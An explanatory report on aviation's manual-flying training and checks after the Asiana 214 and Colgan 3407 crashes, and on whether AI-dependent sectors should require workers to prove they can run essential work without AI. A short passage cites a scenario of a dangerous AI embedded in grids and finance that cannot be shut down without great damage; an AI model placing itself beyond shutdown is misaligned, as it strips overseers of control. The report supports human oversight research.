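# Required manual-flying practice for pilots, and whether sectors that depend on AI could have an equivalent

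## Automation dependence and what it means to fall back on people

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising equipment that steers the aircraft. Regulators still want them to be able to fly by hand, so they issue advice and require training and tests in simulators. Automation dependence means relying on an automated system so much that people can no longer do its work well when it stops. Aviation has faced this problem for decades, and a similar one now arises wherever people hand work over to artificial intelligence (AI). Aviation is therefore the natural place to look for a remedy that other sectors might copy.

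### How crews fly a modern airliner

An airliner has two main automatic controllers. The autopilot holds a heading and an altitude, and the autothrottle controls speed by setting engine power. Pilots load a route into a flight management computer, which can then direct the aircraft from just after take-off until landing. The flight director displays cues showing the pilot where to point the aircraft, but does not control it. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, distinguishes four levels of automation.

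| Level | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Program the flight in advance and monitor it |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | Enter changes of heading, speed and altitude on a control panel |
| Manual | Off | On | Steer by hand, following the flight director, mainly at take-off, initial departure and landing |
| All automation off | Off | Off | Steer and set power by hand with no flight director, for example to avoid a collision or recover from a stall (a loss of lift) |

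Manual flying usually means flying with the autopilot off, whether the autothrottle and flight director are on or off, so it covers both of the lower rows. But a pilot who steers by hand with the autothrottle on is not practising speed control.

Senior FAA officials told the auditors that airline pilots use automated systems about 90 percent of the time. The figure is best read as an informed guess, because the officials said no industry-wide analysis confirms it, and only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot.

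It is clearer that pilots are getting fewer chances to fly by hand. Above 29,000 feet, where aircraft may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, airlines must use the autopilot to keep that separation. By the time of the audit, the FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that draw on automation and satellite navigation, and the auditors expected the chances to fly by hand to keep shrinking. They credited automation with helping to build the country's safety record, but they worried about pilots' skill when it fails or does something unexpected.

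### Why skill fades, and when people need it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators who only watch an automated process lose the skill to run it, yet must take over just when something has gone wrong and the process demands more skill than usual.

Without practice, people first lose the fine parts of a physical skill, especially timing and the size of each correction. An operator who is out of practice therefore overcorrects, and the process starts to swing around its target. He then has to wait to see the effect of each action, and he cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsiness. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is seldom used. Someone who has only been monitoring also lacks a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled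 plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Practice cannot supply that picture in an emergency, but it can shorten the time a person needs to form one. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most training, because their operators have the least to do.

Cost also gives organisations a reason to let human skills decline. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, modelled an organisation that uses both an automated checker and trained staff to find errors, and must decide how much staff practice to pay for. With a better checker, extra staff skill catches fewer additional errors while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical example, an organisation with the weakest checker finds 86.8 percent of errors in normal running and 75.0 percent when the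 checker first fails. With the best checker, it finds 99.3 percent and 21.5 percent. Retraining begins as soon as the checker fails, and within ten periods the gap between the two organisations narrows to 6 percentage points. These figures follow from chosen assumptions and do not measure any real workplace. The loss of skill in the model does not depend on complacency, since managers foresee it and accept it because it is cheaper on average.

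### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, but the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path, was out of service, so the crew had to make a visual approach. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot at the controls had 9,684 flight hours but was still training as a 777 captain and had flown the type for 33.5 hours, alongside instructors.

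*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, describes what happened next. The aircraft came in too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb, because the altitude he had set earlier was above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and none of the three pilots on the flight deck noticed.

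At 500 feet the aircraft was briefly at the correct speed, but it was slowing rapidly and sinking too quickly, with its engines idling. The airline's procedures called for the crew to abandon the approach and climb away. They did not try until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it was too late to climb away. The pilot later told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working".

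The board found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to climb away. It attributed the poor monitoring to expectancy, workload, fatigue and "automation reliance". The contributing factors it listed included complex automatic systems that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described poorly, and inadequate training in visual approaches. Boeing disputed that its equipment was to blame, saying in a statement reported by AJC that all the airplane's systems had performed as designed.

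The NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides report that Asiana's policy was maximum use of automation, and that its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The pilot was making his first visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator. According to the slides, he "was experienced but lacked critical flying skills". In *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the airline, the NTSB asked Asiana to provide for more manual flight in training and in line operations, meaning ordinary flights with passengers or cargo.

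The accident is ambiguous evidence of deskilling, the loss through disuse of a skill a person once had. A pilot who "lacked" the skill may have lost it or may never have properly acquired it, and fatigue and a misunderstood autothrottle mode also contributed to the accident. It better supports the narrower point that thousands of hours in the cockpit were a poor guide to whether this pilot could manage a visual approach in clear weather.

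### Permission, a plan and the ability to take over

Fallback competence is the ability of the people in charge to keep an activity safe and running when its automation or AI is unavailable or not trusted. Not every activity needs it because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a process can shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air has to be kept under control, and much other work, such as running a hospital ward or a power grid, is closer to flying in this respect.

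Human control can mean permission to take over, a written plan for taking over or a demonstrated ability to do so, and discussions of it often fail to distinguish between the three. Permission means that someone is authorized to take over, and a plan sets out who does what afterwards. Ability is demonstrated only when those people have done the work without the system, in realistic conditions, and someone has checked the result. The crew of flight 214 had permission to fly by hand and a written procedure for an approach that was going wrong, but neither helped.

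Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, applies this distinction to financial firms. He argues that firms routinely name human oversight as their safeguard against AI failure, but that the safeguard is real only if the human route is staffed, the staff can still work without the AI, and they practise doing so often enough. One of his examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first queries, with a staffed contact centre as the fallback. This works as long as the centre can absorb the load. But it is tempting to cut the centre because the assistant is doing the work, and the firm's records may then still list a fallback that no longer exists.

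The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* frames human fallback as a practical test of whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week.

"This week" is the demanding part, because retraining people after a failure comes too late to help with that failure. Gan and Gan give the arithmetic. Suppose an organisation needs one unit of skill at all times, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and must wait four periods before new training takes effect. It then needs 1.372 units on the day the system stops, because three rounds of loss reduce that to 1 just before the new training counts.

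### Recommending practice, requiring training, requiring a pass

An authority that wants people to keep a skill can recommend practice, require training, or require them to pass a test. These measures differ in force and in what the authority learns from them.

A regulator that only recommends manual practice may learn nothing about people's manual skills. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert that encourages airlines to promote manual flying, is voluntary. Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not determined whether opportunities to fly by hand had increased. Required training shows that people went through an exercise, but not how well they can perform a year later. Requiring people to pass a test comes closest to demonstrating ability, although the result covers only the tasks in the test and the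 conditions under which candidates attempt them. A pilot can pass such a test without showing much manual flying. One pilot authorised to conduct evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates turn on the autopilot "as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded.

US airlines must provide the simulator training and the checks, but practice by hand on ordinary flights is only recommended. Laws on AI can leave a similar gap between requiring competence and testing it. The European Union's AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027, requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would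 be competent when the AI is unavailable.

### Why the question now arises for AI

Many proposals for keeping AI under control rely on being able to switch it off, which is a practical option only if the work can continue afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers an extreme case, in which a dangerous AI is embedded in power grids, communications and finance, and shutting it down might itself do enormous damage. A bank that distrusts the output of its monitoring model faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

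The old skills do not return when an AI system is removed. *AI Debris* (2026) describes organisations that remove one and are then short of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human judgement. Some of the people they would call on may never have had the skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises this possibility about users who start out with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). How much AI use weakens skill is a separate, empirical question.

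AI services sometimes fail. The analytics company Ookla counted days on which US users reported problems with a service at more than ten times its usual rate. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the total across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, so much of the rise came from one provider. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported simultaneous trouble at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026, with more than 35,000 US complaints about ChatGPT. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), reported that Gemini failed too and remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped.

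That is a fair point against alarm, at least for now. But the disruption lasted only a few hours, and much of what people do with a chatbot can wait that long. Outages are also easy to notice. Shelby considers silent degradation more characteristic of AI. When this happens, the system keeps answering on time and in the right format, but its answers get worse. Someone then has to know the work well enough to notice the problem and decide to work without the system.

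Could an authority require people in sectors that depend on AI to prove, at fixed intervals, that they can keep essential work going without it? Supporters argue that people need the skill before the AI fails, that organisations have financial reasons to let it lapse, and that only a test can show whether a fallback works in practice. Opponents doubt that rules designed for one well-defined task, flying an aircraft, will suit work as varied as medicine, banking and software. They add that practising without AI loses the speed and savings that led organisations to adopt it, and that a second AI provider or a simpler automatic system may be a better backup than a person. They also argue that it is uncertain how much skill the rules preserve even in aviation.

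## What aviation requires of pilots, what it tests and what it only recommends

Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations contains the binding rules for US scheduled airlines, including those on simulator training and checks. The FAA also recommends practices in safety alerts and advisory circulars, but airlines don't have to follow these recommendations.

### Advice on flying by hand

The FAA issued its safety alert on manual flying in January 2013, after an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents showed an increase in manual handling errors. It was concerned that pilots who continuously use the autopilot and autothrottle may become slower to recover the aircraft from an unintended state. It encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand when workload is low and the aircraft is outside the high-altitude airspace where they must use the autopilot. It also mentioned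 flights that carry extra pilots, some of whom may get little practice at the controls. The FAA did not ask airlines to report how much their pilots then flew by hand.

A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), is more specific and says airlines should encourage pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight, when conditions permit. The FAA then included this advice in a much longer advisory circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), which it still lists as active. The FAA states in the circular that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The circular describes one acceptable way to meet the binding training rules, and an airline can propose another.

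The FAA wants pilots to practise with different combinations of automation, and the circular gives five examples.

| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | On | Steer by hand, following the displayed cues |
| On | Off | Off | Steer by hand, following the cues, and set engine power |
| Off | Off | Off | Steer and set power, working out the path from the basic instruments or the view outside |
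| On | On | Off | Set power while the autopilot steers |
| Off | Off | On | Steer by hand without cues |

The combination with the autopilot on gives pilots practice in controlling speed, which went wrong on Asiana flight 214, though it is not manual flying in the usual sense. The FAA also advises airlines against teaching automation as a series of levels, the scheme the inspector general used, because pilots select each system independently and the levels are hard to apply in flight. It prefers that airlines explain which combination suits which situation.

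The advice is deliberately vague about how much pilots should fly by hand. The FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports the number. It also discourages blanket rules such as never flying by hand at night. It advises captains to decide case by case, considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. This discretion is a reasonable precaution on a flight with passengers, but it leaves no minimum. A pilot who regularly flies with cautious captains could get very little practice even if everyone follows the rules and the advice.

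The FAA circular has a more demanding definition of skill, which treats manual flying as a combination of physical control, mental work and communication. For example, a pilot who is descending and turning by hand to line up with the runway's radio beam has to combine information about speed, altitude, bank, pitch and how quickly the aircraft is nearing the beam, while talking to the other pilot and to air traffic control. Accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors during abnormal events, which the FAA links to weaknesses in the mental work.

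This affects what an airline can learn from a test. If a pilot takes over by hand for the last few miles of a visual approach, with the landing gear and flaps already set, an examiner can see whether he holds the aircraft steady. The examiner learns little about whether he can plan a descent, manage speed and cope with a late instruction from a controller. The FAA suggests a harder exercise, much like the task that the crew of flight 214 got wrong, in which pilots fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control.

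The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (revised June 2025) still only makes recommendations, because EASA judged that the problem did not warrant a binding safety directive. EASA found that European airlines' policies vary widely. Some require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

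EASA refers airlines to the FAA's circular as a useful source, but does not endorse extensive hand flying on ordinary flights. It wants airlines first to assess carefully the conditions in which pilots may practise on commercial flights. It also asks them to use recorded flight data to monitor how often, and how far, aircraft deviate from their usual precision, and to adjust their policies in response. The two regulators agree that constant use of automation can erode skill, but they differ on how much practice belongs on passenger flights, where a lapse has real consequences. Neither EASA's bulletin nor the FAA's circular includes a measurement that would resolve this disagreement.

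### A stall accident and an Act of Congress

The binding training rule, by contrast, arose from the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 on 12 February 2009. The plane hit a house while approaching Buffalo, New York, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground. The FAA issued the rule as *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), which summarises the NTSB's findings on the crash.

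Neither pilot noticed on the displays that the aircraft was losing speed. The stick shaker then vibrated the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The captain should have pushed the column forward to lower the nose, but he pulled it back, which raised the nose, slowed the aircraft further and led to a stall from which it did not recover. The NTSB gave his response as the probable cause, and the FAA thought surprise had contributed to that response. The crew at San Francisco four years later also failed to watch its airspeed, but near Buffalo the lapse led to a crash because the captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning.

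The FAA was already revising its training rules, having received recommendations from an advisory committee in 2005 and proposed a comprehensive overhaul a month before the crash. The Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which became law on 1 August 2010, directed the FAA to complete the proposed rule and to require training in recognising, avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets. (An upset is an unintended attitude or speed outside normal flight.) The Act also directed the FAA to make airlines give remedial training to pilots who perform poorly.

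A revised proposal in 2011 drew about 130 comments. Airlines and trade associations called it too prescriptive, while the NTSB and the families of the flight 3407 victims generally supported it. The FAA postponed most of the overhaul because finishing all of it would have taken too long, and kept the parts that dealt with rare but dangerous events. It published the final rule on 12 November 2013.

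Airlines had until 12 March 2019, more than ten years after the Colgan crash, to comply with the main training requirements, a deadline that the FAA's *Air Carrier Training* page also gives. The deadline was this late because many simulators could not accurately reproduce a full stall or an upset. The FAA first had to set technical standards for the simulators, which it did in March 2016, and operators then had to upgrade them.

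Automation was a related concern but not the reason for the rule. Congress was responding to a stall, and the FAA added hand-flown tasks because it considered them the most critical to preventing stalls and upsets. The FAA did list its January 2013 alert among related initiatives, and one of the NTSB recommendations behind the rule, from 1996, mentions upsets that occur while automatic systems are flying the aircraft. The tasks give pilots practice at flying by hand, but nobody chose them, or the interval between sessions, by calculating how much practice would offset thousands of hours on autopilot.

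### What pilots must practise in the simulator

The FAA calls the new exercises extended envelope training, since they take pilots towards and beyond the edge of the speeds and attitudes they meet in normal flight. The current list is in the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*, part of the US government's continuously updated online text of its regulations:

- slow flight, by hand;
- flight without a reliable airspeed reading, by hand;
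- a departure and an arrival on instruments, by hand;
- recovery from an upset;
- recovery from a bounced landing;
- recovery from a full stall with an instructor's guidance and, on aircraft that have one, from the activation of a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward to lower the nose.

Pilots must repeat the bounced-landing exercise every 36 months and all the others every 24 months. They must do so for each type of aircraft they fly, in a full flight simulator of Level C or higher. If an airline can show that it cannot get enough simulator time, the FAA may let it use another method for up to 12 months, and may extend that permission. To accompany the exercises, the 2013 rule added two hours of classroom teaching to the course for newly qualifying pilots and 30 minutes to recurrent training.

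The FAA's advisory circular *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) defines an upset as a nose more than 25 degrees up or more than 10 degrees down, a bank of more than 45 degrees, or a speed that does not suit the conditions even when the aircraft is within those limits. The circular puts prevention first. Pilots should learn to notice when the aircraft is leaving its intended path and correct it before an upset develops. Because Congress mandated upset training, the FAA cannot exempt any Part 121 airline from it.

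In the circular, the FAA tells airlines not to evaluate upset training in proficiency checks or any other session where a pilot's job is at stake. Instructors need to be able to surprise pilots, and the FAA wants them to do so in a spirit of joint learning, without trapping anyone or destroying confidence. Instructors keep working with a pilot until he meets the standard, so a completed session shows only that he reached it, perhaps after several attempts, and not how far below it he had fallen since the previous session.

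Pilots must complete recurrent ground and flight training every 12 months, and captains must do additional flight training every six months. Passing a proficiency check can normally replace the flight training, but under § 121.433, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, it cannot replace extended envelope training.

Simulator practice can also teach the wrong thing. In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 crashed shortly after leaving New York, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. The first officer had reacted to turbulence from another aircraft with rudder movements so large that the vertical stabiliser broke off. The NTSB found that a simulator exercise in the airline's upset programme could have led him to overestimate such turbulence and encouraged him to respond aggressively. The design of the rudder system also contributed to the crash. The 2013 rule therefore requires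 instructors to learn the limits of each simulator they use. For instance, a simulator cannot reproduce sustained acceleration, and it may respond to the controls differently from the aircraft when used outside the range of its flight data.

Upset training is also mandatory outside the United States. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, added it to its international standards in 2014 after working with the FAA and EASA on a common approach. Member states must either adopt these standards or declare how their own rules differ. Since December 2019, Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1974 has required new airline pilots in Europe to take an advanced upset course with at least three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane, whereas the US rule relies on simulators.

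### What the FAA expected the rule to cost and to save

The FAA estimated that the 2013 rule would cost between $274.1 million and $353.7 million from 2019 to 2028, in 2012 dollars. It estimated the benefits at $689.2 million, so slightly more than half of those benefits would cover even the higher cost.

To estimate the benefits, the FAA searched the 22 years from 1988 to 2009 for accidents that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. It found 11, which had caused 601 deaths, 48 serious injuries and 137 minor ones, and used them to project the rule's future benefits. Some commenters objected to the length of the period. When the FAA repeated the calculation with ten years of accidents, the estimated benefits rose by about 17 percent, probably because the deadliest crash, flight 587 in 2001, then counted for more in the yearly average.

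A few large accidents dominate such a calculation. Flight 587 accounts for 265 of the 601 deaths. USAir flight 427 accounts for another 132. It crashed in 1994, when a faulty control unit most likely drove the rudder to its limit in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. These two crashes make up about two-thirds of the deaths, and the FAA claimed only that upset training "may have" prevented or mitigated them. The list also includes Comair flight 5191, whose crew took off from the wrong runway in 2006, killing 49 people. The rule's runway-safety provisions address that kind of error.

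None of these three crashes is a clear case of a pilot losing a manual skill through reliance on automation. The FAA's figures therefore support a package of safety training that includes hand flying, but they don't show that keeping people practised against automation failure is worth the cost by itself. Airlines disputed the figures, telling the FAA that it had underestimated the costs and overestimated the benefits.

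### The proficiency check

The main test of an airline pilot's skill is the proficiency check, which pilots often call a checkride. According to the eCFR, a captain must have passed one within the past 12 months in the type of aircraft he will fly. He must also have completed another check or an approved simulator course within the past six months.

The rule is looser for other pilots. A first officer needs either a check or a simulator course every 12 months, and either a check or line-oriented flight training, which is a simulated flight from start to finish, every 24 months. An airline may choose to check its first officers regularly, but this section of the regulations requires recurring checks only for captains.

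An FAA inspector or a check pilot gives the test. Check pilots need not be government employees. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes them as FAA-approved people with the knowledge, experience and demonstrated ability to evaluate other pilots. They decide whether a pilot is ready to leave training, and later whether the pilot still meets the standard.

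*Appendix F to Part 121*, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lists what the check covers. The check begins with an oral or written examination on the aircraft and an inspection of it before flight. The flying part, most of which can take place in a simulator, covers take-offs, instrument approaches, missed approaches (in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away), steep turns, stall prevention and landings. One take-off includes an engine failure at about the point where it is too late to stop, and pilots of twin-engined aircraft make one landing with only one engine working. Examiners also choose from a list of system failures and emergencies such as fire, smoke and sudden loss of cabin pressure.

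Only one item includes the words "manually controlled". It is an approach with one engine failed, using the instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide aircraft down to a runway. The engine should fail before the final approach begins, and the pilot must continue to touchdown or through a missed approach. Other items also involve hand flying, and the FAA's 2022 circular lists the take-off with an engine failure among the manoeuvres that pilots must fly by hand. Appendix F does not forbid the autopilot on ordinary approaches. Examiners may even test whether pilots use it correctly, which is reasonable, since pilots need that skill every day. But candidates can also engage the autopilot early, and one evaluator told the inspector general that most do.

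Examiners can also waive parts of the test for a pilot already qualified on the aircraft: the steep turns, the holding pattern, two of the three stall-prevention exercises, and either the departure or the arrival. Some of these are among the better tests of handling. Examiners cannot waive the engine failure on take-off or the hand-flown approach on one engine.

The hand-flown approach on one engine is demanding, and a pilot who could not fly it should not carry passengers, but every candidate knows it is coming. The FAA used it as an example in a 2022 circular, which warned that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure underlying skill. The FAA therefore doubts how well the only item in the check that explicitly calls for manual control measures general skill. It recommends that airlines add unexpected scenarios and let them run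 to a natural end. For example, if the trim system (which balances the forces on the controls) runs away, the exercise should continue until the pilot has landed the aircraft in that condition, which is harder than steadying it.

If a pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner may give him extra training on the spot and ask him to repeat it, along with any others that seem necessary. If he still fails, the airline cannot use him until he passes a proficiency check. Unlike ordinary training, the session can end with the pilot losing the right to fly, which gives both him and the airline a strong reason to prepare.

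Since the 2013 rule took full effect, airlines have also had to track pilots who fail repeatedly or perform poorly, and give them remedial training. In 2009, before the rule, the FAA inspected 85 airlines and found that some had no such programme, but by January 2010 all of them had at least part of one.

### Line checks and recent experience

A captain must also pass a line check every 12 months. A check pilot observes at least one flight over a typical part of the airline's network and judges whether the captain performs his duties satisfactorily. The line check is a valuable test of judgement and routine because it is the only part of the standard regime in which an examiner regularly grades pilots on ordinary flights. It reveals little about hand flying, though, because the regulation does not require the captain to disconnect the autopilot for longer than usual, and nothing unusual is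 likely to happen on a typical flight.

Another rule, the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, requires pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. They can do all of them in a simulator, which helps long-haul pilots, who may land only rarely. The rule does not require pilots to land by hand, and nobody grades the attempts.

A pilot who misses the 90-day limit has to make three more take-offs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. These must include a take-off with a simulated engine failure, an instrument approach in the poorest visibility the airline may operate in, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot can ask for more manoeuvres, and must then certify that the pilot is proficient. Regulators therefore treat three months without a take-off or landing as long enough to justify rechecking a pilot's ability, but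 they have set no comparable limit for time without flying a whole arrival by hand.

### The Advanced Qualification Program

Airlines can replace much of this standard regime with an Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), a training and testing plan that each airline designs and the FAA approves. The airline must list the standard requirements that its plan replaces, and the rest still apply. Extended envelope training remains compulsory under an AQP.

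According to the eCFR, an AQP cycle initially lasts up to 24 months and contains at least two evaluation periods of equal length, so each pilot has at least one proficiency evaluation in every 12-month period. If the airline can justify it, the FAA may extend the cycle to 36 months, which allows evaluation periods of up to 18 months. The requirement covers captains and first officers, and unlike the standard rule for first officers, it does not let simulator training replace the evaluation.

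The content of an AQP is more flexible than that of the standard check, which follows a fixed list. Airlines evaluate pilots on a sample of tasks that the FAA has accepted as good indicators of competence. They must test flying skill together with teamwork and crew workload management in a realistic scenario. An AQP can therefore include the long, untidy exercises that the FAA recommends in its circular. How much hand flying it includes depends on the plan the airline and the FAA have agreed on.

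Two features affect whether a test can detect fading skill. In the first, called First Look, instructors assess pilots on selected tasks at the start of a recurrent session, before any briefing or practice. An ordinary training session ends with everyone at the required standard, so the result does not show how well they performed when they arrived. First Look records that starting point, and it comes closer than anything else in the US rules to measuring what pilots retain between sessions.

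The other feature is the no-notice line check. A captain under AQP normally has a line check midway through each evaluation period, but with the FAA's approval an airline can use unannounced checks instead. Every captain must then receive at least one every 24 months, and each year the airline must carry out at least half as many checks as it has captains, spread across all the regions it serves. Captains cannot rehearse for a particular date, but like other line checks, these show how they handle a normal flight and seldom how they would handle a failure.

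AQP airlines must also collect performance data that allow them and the FAA to judge whether the training is working. The standard regime mainly checks whether each pilot has met the requirement, but these data could in principle show whether a group of pilots is getting worse at a task. This data collection may be the more useful part of the aviation model for other sectors to copy, though it requires much more of both the organisation and the regulator than a fixed list of exercises does.

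The table sets out the position of each element for US airline pilots, with EASA's bulletin for comparison.

| Element | Legal force | Interval | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand flying on ordinary flights (FAA alerts of 2013 and 2017, circular of 2022) | Advice | None | No |
| Hand flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights (EASA bulletin, revised 2025) | Advice | None | No |
| Extended envelope training, except bounced landings | Binding | 24 months | No; pilots must complete it satisfactorily |
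| Recovery from a bounced landing | Binding | 36 months | No; pilots must complete it satisfactorily |
| Proficiency check, captains | Binding | 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every 6 months | Yes |
| Proficiency check, other pilots | Binding, but training can take its place | Check or simulator course every 12 months; check or line-oriented training every 24 months | Only if the pilot takes the check |
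| Line check, captains | Binding | 12 months | Yes |
| Three take-offs and landings | Binding | Every 90 days | No, unless the pilot misses the limit |
| AQP evaluation of proficiency | Binding on airlines that choose AQP | Every evaluation period, which lasts up to 12 months at first and up to 18 months after an extension | Yes |
| AQP line check, captains | Binding on airlines that choose AQP | Midway through each evaluation period, or unannounced at least every 24 months | Yes |

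## The case for requiring workers to prove they can do without AI

Economists, doctors, AI safety researchers and writers on corporate governance have all argued that people who work with AI should stay able to work without it. Few of them ask outright for a legal requirement, but their arguments fit together into a case for one:

1. Organisations and laws rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes and to take over when it fails.
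2. People lose skills they don't use, and AI takes away the work that kept those skills in use.
3. An employer that pays for practice bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so employers will tend to pay for too little.
4. An outside body should therefore require people to keep the skill, and should test whether they have it.

Statements 1 to 3 are empirical. Showing that organisations rely on people in this way is easy, but showing how quickly skill fades or how much practice employers would fund on their own is harder. The conclusion is a policy judgement. It also depends on having an affordable test of the right skill, and on failures being harmful enough to justify the expense.

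### Relying on people who are losing practice

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, much of the burden of oversight falls on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell them to check an AI agent's work, but the agent produces plans and actions faster than users can review them. It also asks for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. In the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers also train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could carry over into later systems.

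The World Economic Forum's July 2026 article *The oversight paradox* describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. A good reviewer notices when something important is missing, and lawyers learn to do that by drafting. The article concludes, much as Bainbridge did about plant operators, that better AI can weaken oversight. Researchers have only begun to measure how much skill people lose in this way.

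### Why employers may pay for too little practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides, over two periods, how much of a task to give to a worker who is less productive than its AI. Involving the worker lowers output now but builds skill that the firm can use when the AI fails. If workers cannot leave, the firm gives some practice, mostly to the least skilled, and gives less as the AI becomes more reliable.

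Workers can usually leave, though, and they take their skills with them. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that this gives a firm little reason to pay for training that is useful elsewhere, because a trained worker can get a higher wage from any employer. In one numerical example from Singh and colleagues, one of two identical firms keeps its workers fully involved, while the other leaves as much as it can to the AI. Workers then choose again where to work, so both firms benefit from skills that only one of them paid for. The firm that did not invest earns 7.732 per worker, about 3.6 percent more than the 7.465 earned by the firm that did. The example shows that free-riding can be profitable but not how common it is, and it assumes an AI that cannot do the work alone 72 percent of the time in the first period and 48 percent in the second.

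Competition can also encourage practice. If firms pay similar wages, workers who care about their careers may prefer an employer that builds their skills, and firms may then invest in practice to attract them. In the model, this investment goes mainly to workers whose skill is already close to the AI's level, and they may not be the ones on duty when the system fails. Some employers may therefore gain from paying for practice, but the case for a requirement rests only on the claim that employers cannot be relied on to pay for enough of it.

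Failures also harm people outside the organisation. In a numerical example from Gan and Gan, an organisation that bears the full cost of undetected errors keeps enough skill to find 50 percent of them when its automated checker first fails, while one that bears only 30 percent finds 23 percent. Making organisations liable for the rest of the harm would narrow that gap. But even an organisation that pays for all the harm it causes will try to minimise its average costs, and a rare failure has little effect on an average. That is a reason to require a minimum level of skill as well as relying on lawsuits.

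A minimum skill requirement need not cancel out the benefits of AI. In the same model, suppose an organisation with the best checker must always be able to find at least half of all errors without it. This raises its total costs, including training and the harm from missed errors, by about 15 percent, but they remain less than half those of an organisation with the weakest checker. The comparison assumes that staff already have enough skill to meet the requirement when it starts.

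Inside a company, the loss of skill can be hard to see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that productivity targets may reward staff for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it. In *The three-year test*, Shabad (2026) argues that business cases for AI count the efficiency gains but often ignore the loss of capability. He suggests that boards ask whether a senior leader could defend a major decision from three years earlier, without notes and under hostile questioning. His main example is Danske Bank, whose chief executive resigned in 2018 over a money-laundering scandal. Denmark's financial regulator found that the bank's leaders could not answer some of its questions. The example is weak support for a test that forbids notes, because Shabad doesn't link the failure to AI and the regulator also criticised the bank for documenting its decisions poorly.

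### Seventy-two hours without AI

A requirement could test whether people can do the work with the AI switched off, or whether they notice when an AI they are using gives a wrong answer. Someone may have one ability without the other. A radiologist who reads scans well on her own may still trust the AI enough to approve its mistake, and a manager may spot an absurd figure in a forecast that he could not have produced himself.

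The proposed 72-hour test would check whether workers can do the work without AI. The essay that proposes it applies the idea to chemical plants, where AI mostly advises operators on settings, sorts alarms and predicts breakdowns. Separate safety systems shut equipment down if, for example, the pressure gets too high, whatever the AI is doing. The concern is that operators will come to depend on AI to understand what is happening in the plant, and become unable to run it safely for one to three days without that help.

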